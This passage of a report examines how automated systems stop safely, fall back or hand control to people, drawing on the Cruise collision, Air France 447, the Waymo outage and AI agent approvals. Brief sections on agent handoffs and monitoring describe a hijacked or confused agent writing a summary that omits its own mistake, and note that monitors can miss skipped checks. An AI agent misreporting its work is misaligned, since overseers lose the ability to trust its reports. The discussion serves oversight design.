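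Two other sources suggest that the physical harm from standing still has so far been limited. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that San Francisco's emergency responders counted at least 55 cases of interference by robotaxis, and that the fire department later raised the figure to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases had harmed a person. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, spent 20 months investigating Cruise robotaxis that braked too hard or became immobilised. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) records that none of the immobilisations it reviewed led to a crash or an injury, and that the risk depended heavily on where the car stood and whether others could see it. In Cruise's fleet, hard braking caused more recorded injuries than immobilisation did. Among 7,632 hard-braking events, some of them justified, NHTSA found that Cruise's cars had contributed to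 ten crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user.

Neither source settles the question for ambulances. If a patient dies after a two-minute delay, doctors can rarely say whether the delay mattered, and a crash database does not record the case. The risk also grows when many cars stop at once for the same reason, as Waymo's did during a power cut in San Francisco.

Tandon and colleagues want cars to take instructions from people at the scene, so that a police officer could wave a stopped robotaxi out of the way. They cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures about 97% of the time, taking roughly 0.6 seconds. Its developers tested it under controlled conditions with a fixed set of gestures, and smoke or bad weather at a real emergency could make it much less accurate.

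### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. Most of the public information comes from two reports Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The entries below come from Koopman's timeline, which combines data from both reports. Times are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

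| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian steps onto the crossing against the signal. The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver are accelerating towards it side by side |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
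| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. The software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | The car comes to a standstill |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within +5 | Remote assistance staff connect and see the car already moving |
| +5.8 | Wheel slip, caused by the pedestrian's legs, triggers a degraded mode that slows the car |
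| +8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured but survived. The driver of the Nissan fled.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company designed its software to choose a response after each collision based on factors such as the point of impact, the other road users involved and the apparent severity. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. In this crash, the software chose to pull over because it had misread a frontal collision as a lateral one. Pulling over also offered little benefit. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb and that its software failed to recognise this.

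The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second. If it had waited about three seconds longer, the remote staff would have been connected before it moved, though they would still have needed time to understand what had happened. Koopman recommends such a wait after any collision, and says a car should not move until its software has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath. Several of the car's sensors had picked up signs of the pedestrian, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

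A separate check on how well the car was moving ended the dragging early. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to Quinn Emanuel's report. The check detected only that the wheels were not behaving as they should, which was enough to justify a stop. It did not identify a person either.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pullovers because the public had criticised it for robotaxis that blocked streets, though he has no direct evidence of this. A rule that clears the lane faster reduces obstruction but also makes a car more likely to move when it should not. After a collision, moving wrongly is much worse than waiting unnecessarily, because waiting for help usually causes a traffic jam, while driving over an injured person can kill them.

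Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said that with the update the car would have stayed still. Using its own driving data and simulations, it estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could otherwise have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For one of the two commissioned reports, Quinn Emanuel's lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. The other, by Exponent, is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, which makes their unfavourable findings about the pullover easier to believe.

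### Halting a falling market

When a stock exchange halts trading during a steep fall, investors have time to check the news and find money, but they can't sell. China's experience in January 2016 shows how the prospect of a halt can make a fall worse.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that automatically halted trading when the CSI 300 index of large companies moved too far. A move of 5% from the previous day's close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell by 5%. After trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about seven minutes. On 7 January, the index hit both thresholds again, and trading ended for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

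Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of why an approaching halt can speed up a fall. Their market contains two groups of investors who disagree about how fast the economy will grow. The argument runs as follows:

1. Optimists borrow from pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. This is tolerable while the market is open, because they can sell a little whenever the price drops.
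2. During a halt they can't sell. A large enough fall before the market reopens would wipe them out, so they have to pay off their loans before the halt begins.
3. Pessimists have to buy the shares that the optimists give up, and will do so only at a price they themselves consider fair.
4. As a halt becomes more likely, the price therefore moves towards the pessimists' valuation. Each piece of bad news now lowers the price twice, directly and by bringing the halt closer.
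5. Prices swing more widely near the threshold, which makes it more likely that the market will reach it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In a simplified example, optimists think a share is worth 100 and pessimists think it is worth 90. If the pessimists own a tenth of the wealth, the price in normal trading is around 99. At a halt it is close to 90, however few pessimists there are, because only the pessimists' valuation affects the price once nobody can hold shares on credit.

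In Chen and colleagues' model, halts can leave investors better or worse off, depending on why they trade. A halt does damage when it prevents people from sharing risks, and can help when it interrupts irrational speculation.

The events in China do not prove that the circuit breaker caused the crash either. Investors were already worried about a weakening currency and the end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders, and prices kept falling that month after the regulator had suspended the rule. The gap of two percentage points between the thresholds is easier to criticise, because after the first halt, anyone who feared being unable to sell for the rest of the day had a strong reason to sell at once.

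Other halts seem to have helped. In the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic mechanism paused trading in a major stock index future for five seconds. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (SEC and Commodity Futures Trading Commission, 2010) reported that selling pressure eased during the pause and that prices steadied and then began to recover. In March 2020, US share trading halted for 15 minutes on four days after falls of 7%, and the market did not reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of those days. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market as intended. However, the group's members helped to run the system, so it had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts. Still, the contrast with China suggests that a short pause with a distant second threshold is much less likely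 to cause a rush than one that leads traders to expect an imminent closure.

A similar rush could happen outside finance whenever people can see a shutdown coming and would lose something by acting late. If customers hear that an online shop will close its automated refund desk after a certain number of claims, they have a reason to file theirs immediately, which makes the desk close sooner.

### When a medical treatment cannot simply cease

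Some medical devices measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment automatically. An insulin system, for example, reads blood sugar every few minutes and changes the dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (2023) covers these devices in its guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers who don't follow it need another way to show that their device is safe.

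The guidance asks manufacturers to plan fallback modes, which are the modes a device enters when it can no longer safely adjust the treatment by itself, for instance after losing its sensor. Manufacturers have to consider what triggers the mode, what the device does in it, and how the user learns of the change and takes over. Switching off is only one possible answer, and the right one depends on how quickly the patient would suffer from too much or too little treatment:

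- **Hold the last dose.** This may suit a drug that supports blood pressure, because its effect wears off within minutes. It is dangerous if the last dose was itself the result of a faulty reading.
- **Switch to a preset dose.** This avoids carrying a faulty adjustment forward, but takes no account of how the patient is doing at that moment.
- **Reduce or stop the dose.** This may suit a sedative, where too much can stop the patient's breathing, as long as waking up is not dangerous in itself.

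If Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin system loses reliable sensor readings, it gives a fixed background dose for up to 90 minutes and then switches to the rates the patient programmed in advance. Stopping insulin altogether would prevent an overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets none can become dangerously ill within hours.

A fallback mode like this mostly delays harm so that a nurse or the patient can respond before serious damage occurs. The manufacturer therefore has to compare how long the fallback dose remains safe with how long a person is likely to take to respond, including at night, when the patient may sleep through an alarm.

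### Many users on one model

Offices that rely on AI services face the same problem. In 2026, US lawmakers proposed several bills on emergency controls for AI, one of which would force developers to slow, suspend or shut down models at risk of causing catastrophic damage. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that workflows built around a model could break down overnight if it became unavailable. This is a vendor's opinion, and he gives no figures for actual losses.

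The article recommends listing which processes depend on which model, preparing a fallback for the important ones, and not relying on a single provider. The list has to identify the model behind each product as well as the supplier. A company may buy a support agent from one firm and a backup from another, but if both run on the same model, they can stop together. A shared fault can disable all of a plant's sensors at once in the same way.

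### What it costs to keep running

A fail-operational design avoids many of these harms by keeping the essential function running after a fault. This requires spare capacity, which in an automated car means a second power supply, overlapping sensors, and separate programs that check each other's results.

Even a safe stop requires some of this equipment. Stolte and colleagues describe an automated car with a separate emergency stop system called Safe Halt. While the main driving software is working, it also plans an emergency path, with a maximum speed for each point, so the car already has a route to a stopping place when that software fails.

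How much backup a car needs depends on how far it has to travel before it stops. At 120 km/h, a car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 11 seconds and 185 metres to stop in its lane. If it has to drive to an exit five kilometres away at 60 km/h, it needs five minutes. The backup power, sensors and steering then have to last about 27 times as long, and the car has to handle junctions and other traffic along the way. At a minimum, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium asks that a car always be able to make a controlled stop, and that it stay stopped even without power.

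Identical backups can also fail from the same cause, as a plant's sensors can. Kröger and Brettin cite nuclear plants, where engineers found that adding more units of the same kind was not enough to reach very low failure rates. They also needed different designs, such as two types of diesel generator for emergency power. Different designs cost more to develop and maintain, and engineers have to test each one alone and in combination with the others.

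Degraded modes are a cheaper way to keep some of the function. A car in a degraded mode stays within narrower limits, for example by driving more slowly in freezing conditions. Some software guardrails likewise replace a forbidden action with a safe one. But a degraded mode is a new way of operating, which can have its own mistakes, and it relies on a correct diagnosis. A car with one failed camera can slow down and continue, provided its software has correctly identified the failed camera and confirmed that the others are working.

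Kröger and Brettin expect better driving systems to need fewer stops and to handle more of them without human help. They consider this technically possible but very demanding, and they warn that the added complexity brings new uncertainties. They regard help from outside the car as indispensable in the early years of automated driving.

### When a stop is still the least bad option

The main argument for stopping anyway is that a system can't continue safely without a correct diagnosis. It needs accurate information about which of its parts still work and what is around it. Without that information, every further action is risky, and a clever recovery manoeuvre can do more harm than attempting none.

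The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium lists faults for which stopping in the traffic lane may be the best or the only choice. They include a broken axle, several redundant sensors that give conflicting readings, a swarm of insects that blinds many sensors at once, and a cyberattack for which the car has no countermeasure. In the worst of these cases the driving system can no longer drive the car, and without a controlled stop, the car would roll on until it lost momentum or hit something.

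Standing still also makes the system predictable. Other drivers can steer around a stationary car with its hazard lights on, and rescuers know where to find it. The Cruise car had these advantages when it first stopped, but lost them when it moved off because of a wrong diagnosis. NHTSA found that none of the immobilisations it reviewed caused an injury, which is some support for stopping, but those cases involved robotaxis in cities and are weak evidence about motorways.

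The argument for stopping is much weaker when the process is preventing harm. If a drug pump loses its blood pressure sensor, it can no longer track the patient's condition, but stopping the drug may be the most dangerous response. Continuing at a dose that a doctor approved beforehand is safer than stopping or adjusting the dose without a reading, and it does not depend on the faulty sensor. Designers need to choose that default before the device goes into use, because neither the device nor a nurse responding to the alarm can be relied on to work it out in time.

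## Handing control to a human

A drug pump that loses its sensor can fall back on a preset dose for a limited time, after which a nurse has to decide what to do. Many automated systems reach a similar point, where a person has knowledge or authority that the system lacks. But a handoff usually takes longer than a shutdown and depends on someone who may be busy, asleep or out of practice.

### Six steps of a handoff

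*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a driver's response into perceiving the alert, understanding it, choosing a response, moving hands and feet to the controls, and steering or braking. Combining the last two into a single step, acting, and adding the request at the start and a confirmation at the end gives six steps that also apply outside driving.

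| Step | How it can fail | What the automation should do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Request | It comes too late, or goes to someone who is off duty | Ask while it can still run safely, and have a second person to ask |
| Noticing | The person is asleep, or has learned to ignore alerts | Repeat the alert more strongly, with sound or vibration |
| Understanding | The person hears the alarm but doesn't know its cause | Keep the process steady and show which information is unreliable |
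| Deciding | The person freezes, or picks a familiar answer that doesn't fit | Hold back irreversible actions and offer workable options |
| Acting | The person overreacts, or lacks the access to do anything | Keep the process within safe limits until the person's control is steady |
| Confirming control | Both sides act at once, or neither does | Stay in charge until the person explicitly accepts, then stop acting |

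The automation has to keep working until the person is in control. If it switches off as soon as it asks the person to take over, nobody is in control until they do. In most designs, an automated car therefore keeps driving, and often slows down, while it waits for the driver.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin a manoeuvre to reach its minimal risk condition, and the driver may notice only when it is half finished. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) examined this situation in four studies. Drivers often preferred a different manoeuvre from the car's, and this was the main reason they intervened.

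Guidance differs on whether the driver should always be able to override an automated car. Under a scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, the driver can always override the car's manoeuvre by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a switch. The industry's scale of automation allows a level 4 car to refuse the driver's input if this reduces the risk of a crash. Karakaya found that the car can reduce the risk of a collision in some circumstances by helping the driver decide, for example by taking account of traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

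### How long drivers take

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself, and may be reading or watching a film. The car then sounds an alert, perhaps because a crashed vehicle blocks the lane, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button.

Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The table shows the effects they found by comparing conditions within the same study. The time budget is the time from the request until the automation reaches its limit.

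| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task\* | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Some alert instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone\* | −1.41 s |

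\* Based on five or fewer studies.

Designers can act on two of these effects by making sure alerts are not only visual and by having the car prompt drivers to put their phones in a holder. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

Drivers with a longer time budget took longer to take over, and takeover time depends partly on motivation. The 19.8-second average comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Their slower response doesn't mean that the extra time made them less able, and a designer can't treat 2.72 seconds as a fixed human limit.

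Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals may have taken much longer than the means suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 12 would need more than 7 seconds, a common time budget in takeover research, and one in 100 would need more than 10.

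### Fast takeovers and good ones

A driver can grab the wheel quickly and still steer into another car. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a good takeover needs. They count the takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressure on the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. The driver then still has to steady the car and avoid whatever caused the request. They therefore split the budget into two parts:

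**time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.**

Liang and colleagues took ten studies that had recommended a time budget and subtracted the takeover time from each budget. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to respond and had a further 6 seconds left, so most of the budget is for what happens after the driver's first input. In one experiment that compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' chosen limit.

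A time budget can also be too long. Drivers under severe time pressure tend to overreact, so extra seconds help at first. Beyond some point they add little, and a driver who sees no danger may dismiss the request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues describe this relationship as an inverted U, but they based it on a qualitative comparison and can't say where the peak lies. Recommendations in the studies they list range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues would prefer a budget that adapts to the driver and the traffic, but the car would then have to predict the driver's takeover time before sending the request.

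The range of the car's sensors also limits how long the driver has to take over. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 290 metres in 8.65 seconds, the sum of the two averages above. If its sensors can't recognise an obstacle until it is 150 metres away, the driver has at most 4.5 seconds. Slowing down while the request is active gives the driver some more time, but a car whose sensors have too short a range needs to handle the obstacle itself.

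Researchers also disagree about what a good takeover is. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators of the outcome. One common measure is the shortest time to collision during the takeover, where a longer time indicates less danger. A driver can score well on this measure by braking hard, which is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind. Studies that use different measures can reach opposite conclusions about the same design.

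### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected took place in real cars. Takeover times didn't differ significantly between more and less realistic simulators, but no simulator can put volunteers in real danger, and volunteers usually expect something to happen.

This is a serious limitation because practice matters. Drivers took over a full second faster the second time, often within the same session, whereas the owner of a reliable automated car might get one urgent request a year. Zhang and colleagues also left out drowsiness and the length of the automated drive, because many studies didn't record them. Both probably matter a great deal on a long motorway journey.

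Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers on real roads from four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These are mostly faster than the simulator results, but the people in such test programmes are usually trained drivers whose job is to watch the road. Their times are therefore little evidence of how quickly an owner who is answering an email would take over.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the out-of-the-loop problem

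The longer an automated system works well, the less prepared its operators may be to take over from it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, set out the reasons in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which leaves operators with the tasks that were too difficult to automate. Many of these arise in emergencies.

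Automation also weakens the abilities an operator needs to take over. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be close to a beginner when it fails. Knowledge that is rarely used becomes harder to recall. Operators can't make up for this by watching closely. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

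She also describes how operators in manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm hasn't had that preparation. The most reliable systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore require the most investment in training.

Researchers call the difficulty of taking over when automation fails the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested it with a navigation task in which participants made decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Participants with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide on their own. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this poorer grasp was that participants had gone from working out answers to receiving them. Those who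 kept more of the decisions for themselves lost less of their grasp of the situation.

A shop could have its staff handle a random sample of ordinary refunds every week, even though the agent could do them. This gives up some of the labour savings, but the staff will still know the current policy and what a normal claim looks like when the agent hands over a difficult case.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The account below follows the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigator.

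Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work with inconsistent readings, so it disconnected and the two copilots had to fly the aircraft. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier to rest. Times are in minutes and seconds after the disconnection.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot disconnects at about 35,000 feet, followed by the automatic thrust control. The copilot in the right-hand seat takes the controls almost at once |
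| First seconds | He pulls the nose up and the aircraft starts to climb. A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 0:46 | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The copilot keeps making nose-up inputs, and the aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
| About 1:35 | The left-hand copilot takes control without announcing it. The right-hand copilot takes it back almost immediately, also without saying so |
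| About 1:38 | The captain returns. The aircraft has stalled and is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The BEA concluded that the crew never formally identified the stall.

The pilot made his first input within seconds, which is a very fast takeover by the measure used in driving studies, but he never took effective action. The aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the disconnection, so the time available for a simple correction was much shorter than the time to impact.

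The crew had good reasons to be confused. No cockpit message clearly indicated that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. The flight director display at times showed cues that may have encouraged them to pull up. The stall warning was also misleading at low speed. It ignored readings of the wing's angle to the air when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back.

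Neither copilot had trained in manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Bainbridge had described this loss of practice. The autopilot flew almost all of the cruise, then disconnected, leaving the copilots to fly manually at night, near storms, with faulty instruments and less stall protection than usual.

Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so the accident doesn't show that such handoffs always fail. On flight 447, the speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, and holding pitch and thrust steady would probably have kept the aircraft safe until they recovered. A clear instruction to do so might have helped the crew more than a faster alarm.

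### When many vehicles call at once

Remote operators can each look after many automated vehicles as long as the vehicles need help at different times. A common cause, such as a storm, can make them all call together. If every call takes the same time, the last callers wait for

**(vehicles ÷ operators − 1) × time per call.**

Suppose 100 vehicles call 10 operators at once and each call takes 2 minutes. The operators answer 10 vehicles immediately, 10 more after 2 minutes, and so on. The last 10 wait 18 minutes, and the average wait is 9 minutes. Doubling the staff to 20 cuts the longest wait to 8 minutes. Cutting it to 2 minutes would require 50 operators, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

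A steady stream of requests can cause the same problem with little warning. Ten operators who spend two minutes on each request can handle five a minute. Waits stay short at four requests a minute, but at six the queue grows by one vehicle every minute. After an hour, a vehicle joining the queue has 60 ahead of it and waits 12 minutes.

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 vehicles (*Advice, not control*, Waymo, 2026). If the entire fleet were on the road, each vehicle could use about 1.4 minutes of staff time per hour before requests began to pile up. The true margin is unknown, because some vehicles are parked and some staff have other duties, such as dealing with emergency services. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often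 their vehicles need help, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

The same investigation criticizes communication delays, whose one-way averages ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Delays this long matter if someone steers a car remotely, but Waymo's cars drive themselves and its staff answer their questions. For a car that has stopped to wait for an answer, a quarter of a second is trivial compared with several minutes in a queue.

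A quick answer can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt. Waymo says its cars can reject an agent's advice, but this car followed the wrong answer. Operators with a long queue are under pressure to shorten each call, which makes such mistakes more likely.

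### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

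The system coped for about five hours. In its answers to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reports the first dark traffic signals at noon and says that requests rose far above the usual volume at about 5 p.m. Response times grew, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. This sequence is consistent with a queue that exceeded its limit, but Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders can't compare them with the calculation above.

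Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how many cars were waiting for an answer at a dark signal.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 separate reports of incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine heading to a fire, and a third caused an obstruction at the burning substation. Seven of the reports involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

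Staff at the city's emergency call centre then rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The agency says its records probably miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. It also says it often can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Waymo's suspension of rides didn't clear the streets, and reports peaked afterward, between 6 and 8 p.m. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), people had to retrieve vehicles in at least 63 cases. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS notes that operators may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they treat each request separately.

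There had been a warning before the event, which Waymo called a unique challenge. In June 2025, during an earlier emergency, the city's dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

Waymo's main fix is to let staff mark an area as having no power, which gives cars there the context to cross dark signals with fewer requests for confirmation. One human decision then replaces hundreds of identical ones. In the example with 100 vehicles and 10 operators, if such a mark made 90 of the calls unnecessary, the other ten would get an immediate answer. However, a wrong mark would affect every car in the area. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals.

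### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent can ask a person to approve a single action, or it can hand over a whole task. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, make a similar distinction for critical infrastructure. A system with a human in the loop can't proceed until someone approves, while one with a human on the loop runs by itself under a supervisor who can interrupt it or take control. They recommend required approval for decisions with serious consequences and supervision for stable, routine operation. They base their argument on existing literature and did not run an experiment.

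An approval request is the easier kind of handoff because the agent can hold the action until the answer arrives. Its weakness is approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests, nearly all of them harmless, stop reading them. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, and named approval fatigue as a reason to change the system.

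A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking, since most requests may deserve approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It is unknown whether they catch more mistakes that way, and all these figures come from the company that sells the agent.

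The simplest way to give a supervisor more time for each request is to have the agent ask less often. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and the supervisor spends 10 seconds on each, or about 33 minutes a day. If the agent asks only about the ten actions that nobody could undo, the supervisor can spend more than 3 minutes on each in the same total time. Engineers can make many of the other requests unnecessary by confining the agent to an isolated workspace with limited files and network access. Anthropic (2025) reported in *Beyond permission prompts* that this cut requests by 84% in its internal use.

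### Taking over a running task

Taking over a task is harder than approving an action, because the person inherits everything the agent has already done. An agent may have made hundreds of tool calls, and the mistake that matters may be an early one that looked harmless.

The reviewer can't rely on another model to find the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. The best method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but found the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer models are probably better at this, but even a plausible explanation from a model still needs checking. Reading the final output isn't enough either, because it may not show that a check was skipped, as in Mohammadi's support desk.

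The person also needs to know that the agent has stopped. If a clerk starts a refund while the agent is still retrying it, the customer may get the money twice. The copilots of flight 447 had a similar problem when control passed back and forth between them without either saying so. In software, the harness can enforce the transfer by removing the agent's write access to the account before giving it to the clerk. The agent can keep read access so the clerk can still ask it questions.

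### What a handoff message has to contain

In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) sorted 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research into six broad categories. Several apply directly to a handoff, including reporting the robot's state, announcing a change of mode, helping the person decide, and settling who may authorise a restart. The researchers separate status information from decision support because a person can have all the data and still not know what to do. They also want a decision aid to explain its suggestions and indicate when it lacks the data to make one.

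They wrote for robots, and nobody has tested their categories on messages from AI agents, but the needs are similar. For the refund desk, a useful message would cover the following:

- **The decision needed:** whether to refund $240 for a coat that the customer returned 11 days after the deadline.
- **The reason for the handoff:** the policy allows exceptions for illness, and the agent can't verify the customer's claim.
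- **What has already happened:** the agent has confirmed the order and the return, has paid nothing, and has promised an answer by 5 p.m.
- **What is uncertain:** the only evidence of illness is the customer's own message.
- **The options:** refund, store credit or refusal, all of which this clerk has the authority to grant.
- **The default:** if nobody answers by 5 p.m., the payment stays on hold and the customer gets a message about the delay.

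The facts in the handoff message should come from the shop's records wherever possible. A hijacked or confused agent could write a convincing summary that leaves out its own mistake, so the harness should fill in the payments and pending actions and label the agent's explanation as the agent's. A clerk with 50 such cases will skim a two-page history, so the message should start with the decision the clerk needs to make and link to the full log.

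### When a handoff works

A handoff works only if detecting the problem and taking over together take less time than the harm takes to occur. Designers should use the takeover time of a slow responder on a busy day, including the wait in the queue for a remote operator. With 7 seconds available, drivers may meet this condition on average while one in 12 slow readers fails it. The condition is much easier to meet if the system holds the action until someone answers, as with a refund that waits for approval.

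The person also needs context and authority. The copilots of flight 447 had full authority over the aircraft but did not understand the situation well enough to use it. San Francisco's dispatchers knew which car was blocking an ambulance but lacked the authority to move it, so they had to ask Waymo. A handoff should go to someone who has both context and authority, or who can get whichever is missing in the time available.

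Finally, the process needs a default action that stays safe for as long as nobody answers. One self-driving car can reasonably wait ten seconds at a dark traffic signal, but it is dangerous for dozens to wait for minutes in streets that ambulances need. A better default might change with time, so that a car first waits, then proceeds if it can treat the junction as a four-way stop, and otherwise leaves the traffic lane and parks. Where no default stays safe long enough, as in an aircraft in flight, the person has to be trained and aware of the situation before the request comes.

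## Detecting a fault early

A shutdown or handoff can begin only after a person or monitor detects the fault. Earlier detection leaves more time for both, but a monitor that acts on weaker evidence gives more false alarms. Designers have to decide how many false alarms they will accept for a given gain in warning time.

### What to monitor

A monitor can observe an AI process at several points, and each has a blind spot.

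| Signal | At the refund desk | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Customer messages, policy documents, results from tools | A fault in how the agent handles ordinary requests |
| Outputs | Replies to customers | A skipped check that leaves the reply unchanged |
| Actions | Calls to the payment and order systems | Harm spread over many actions that are each allowed |
| Resource use | Steps, retries, time and computing cost | A wrong refund that the agent pays quickly |
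| Effects on the world | Money leaving the account, complaints | Nothing that matters, but the evidence arrives late |

A bank statement comes too late to prevent a wrong refund, but a faulty or hijacked agent can't easily distort it, because the bank produces it independently.

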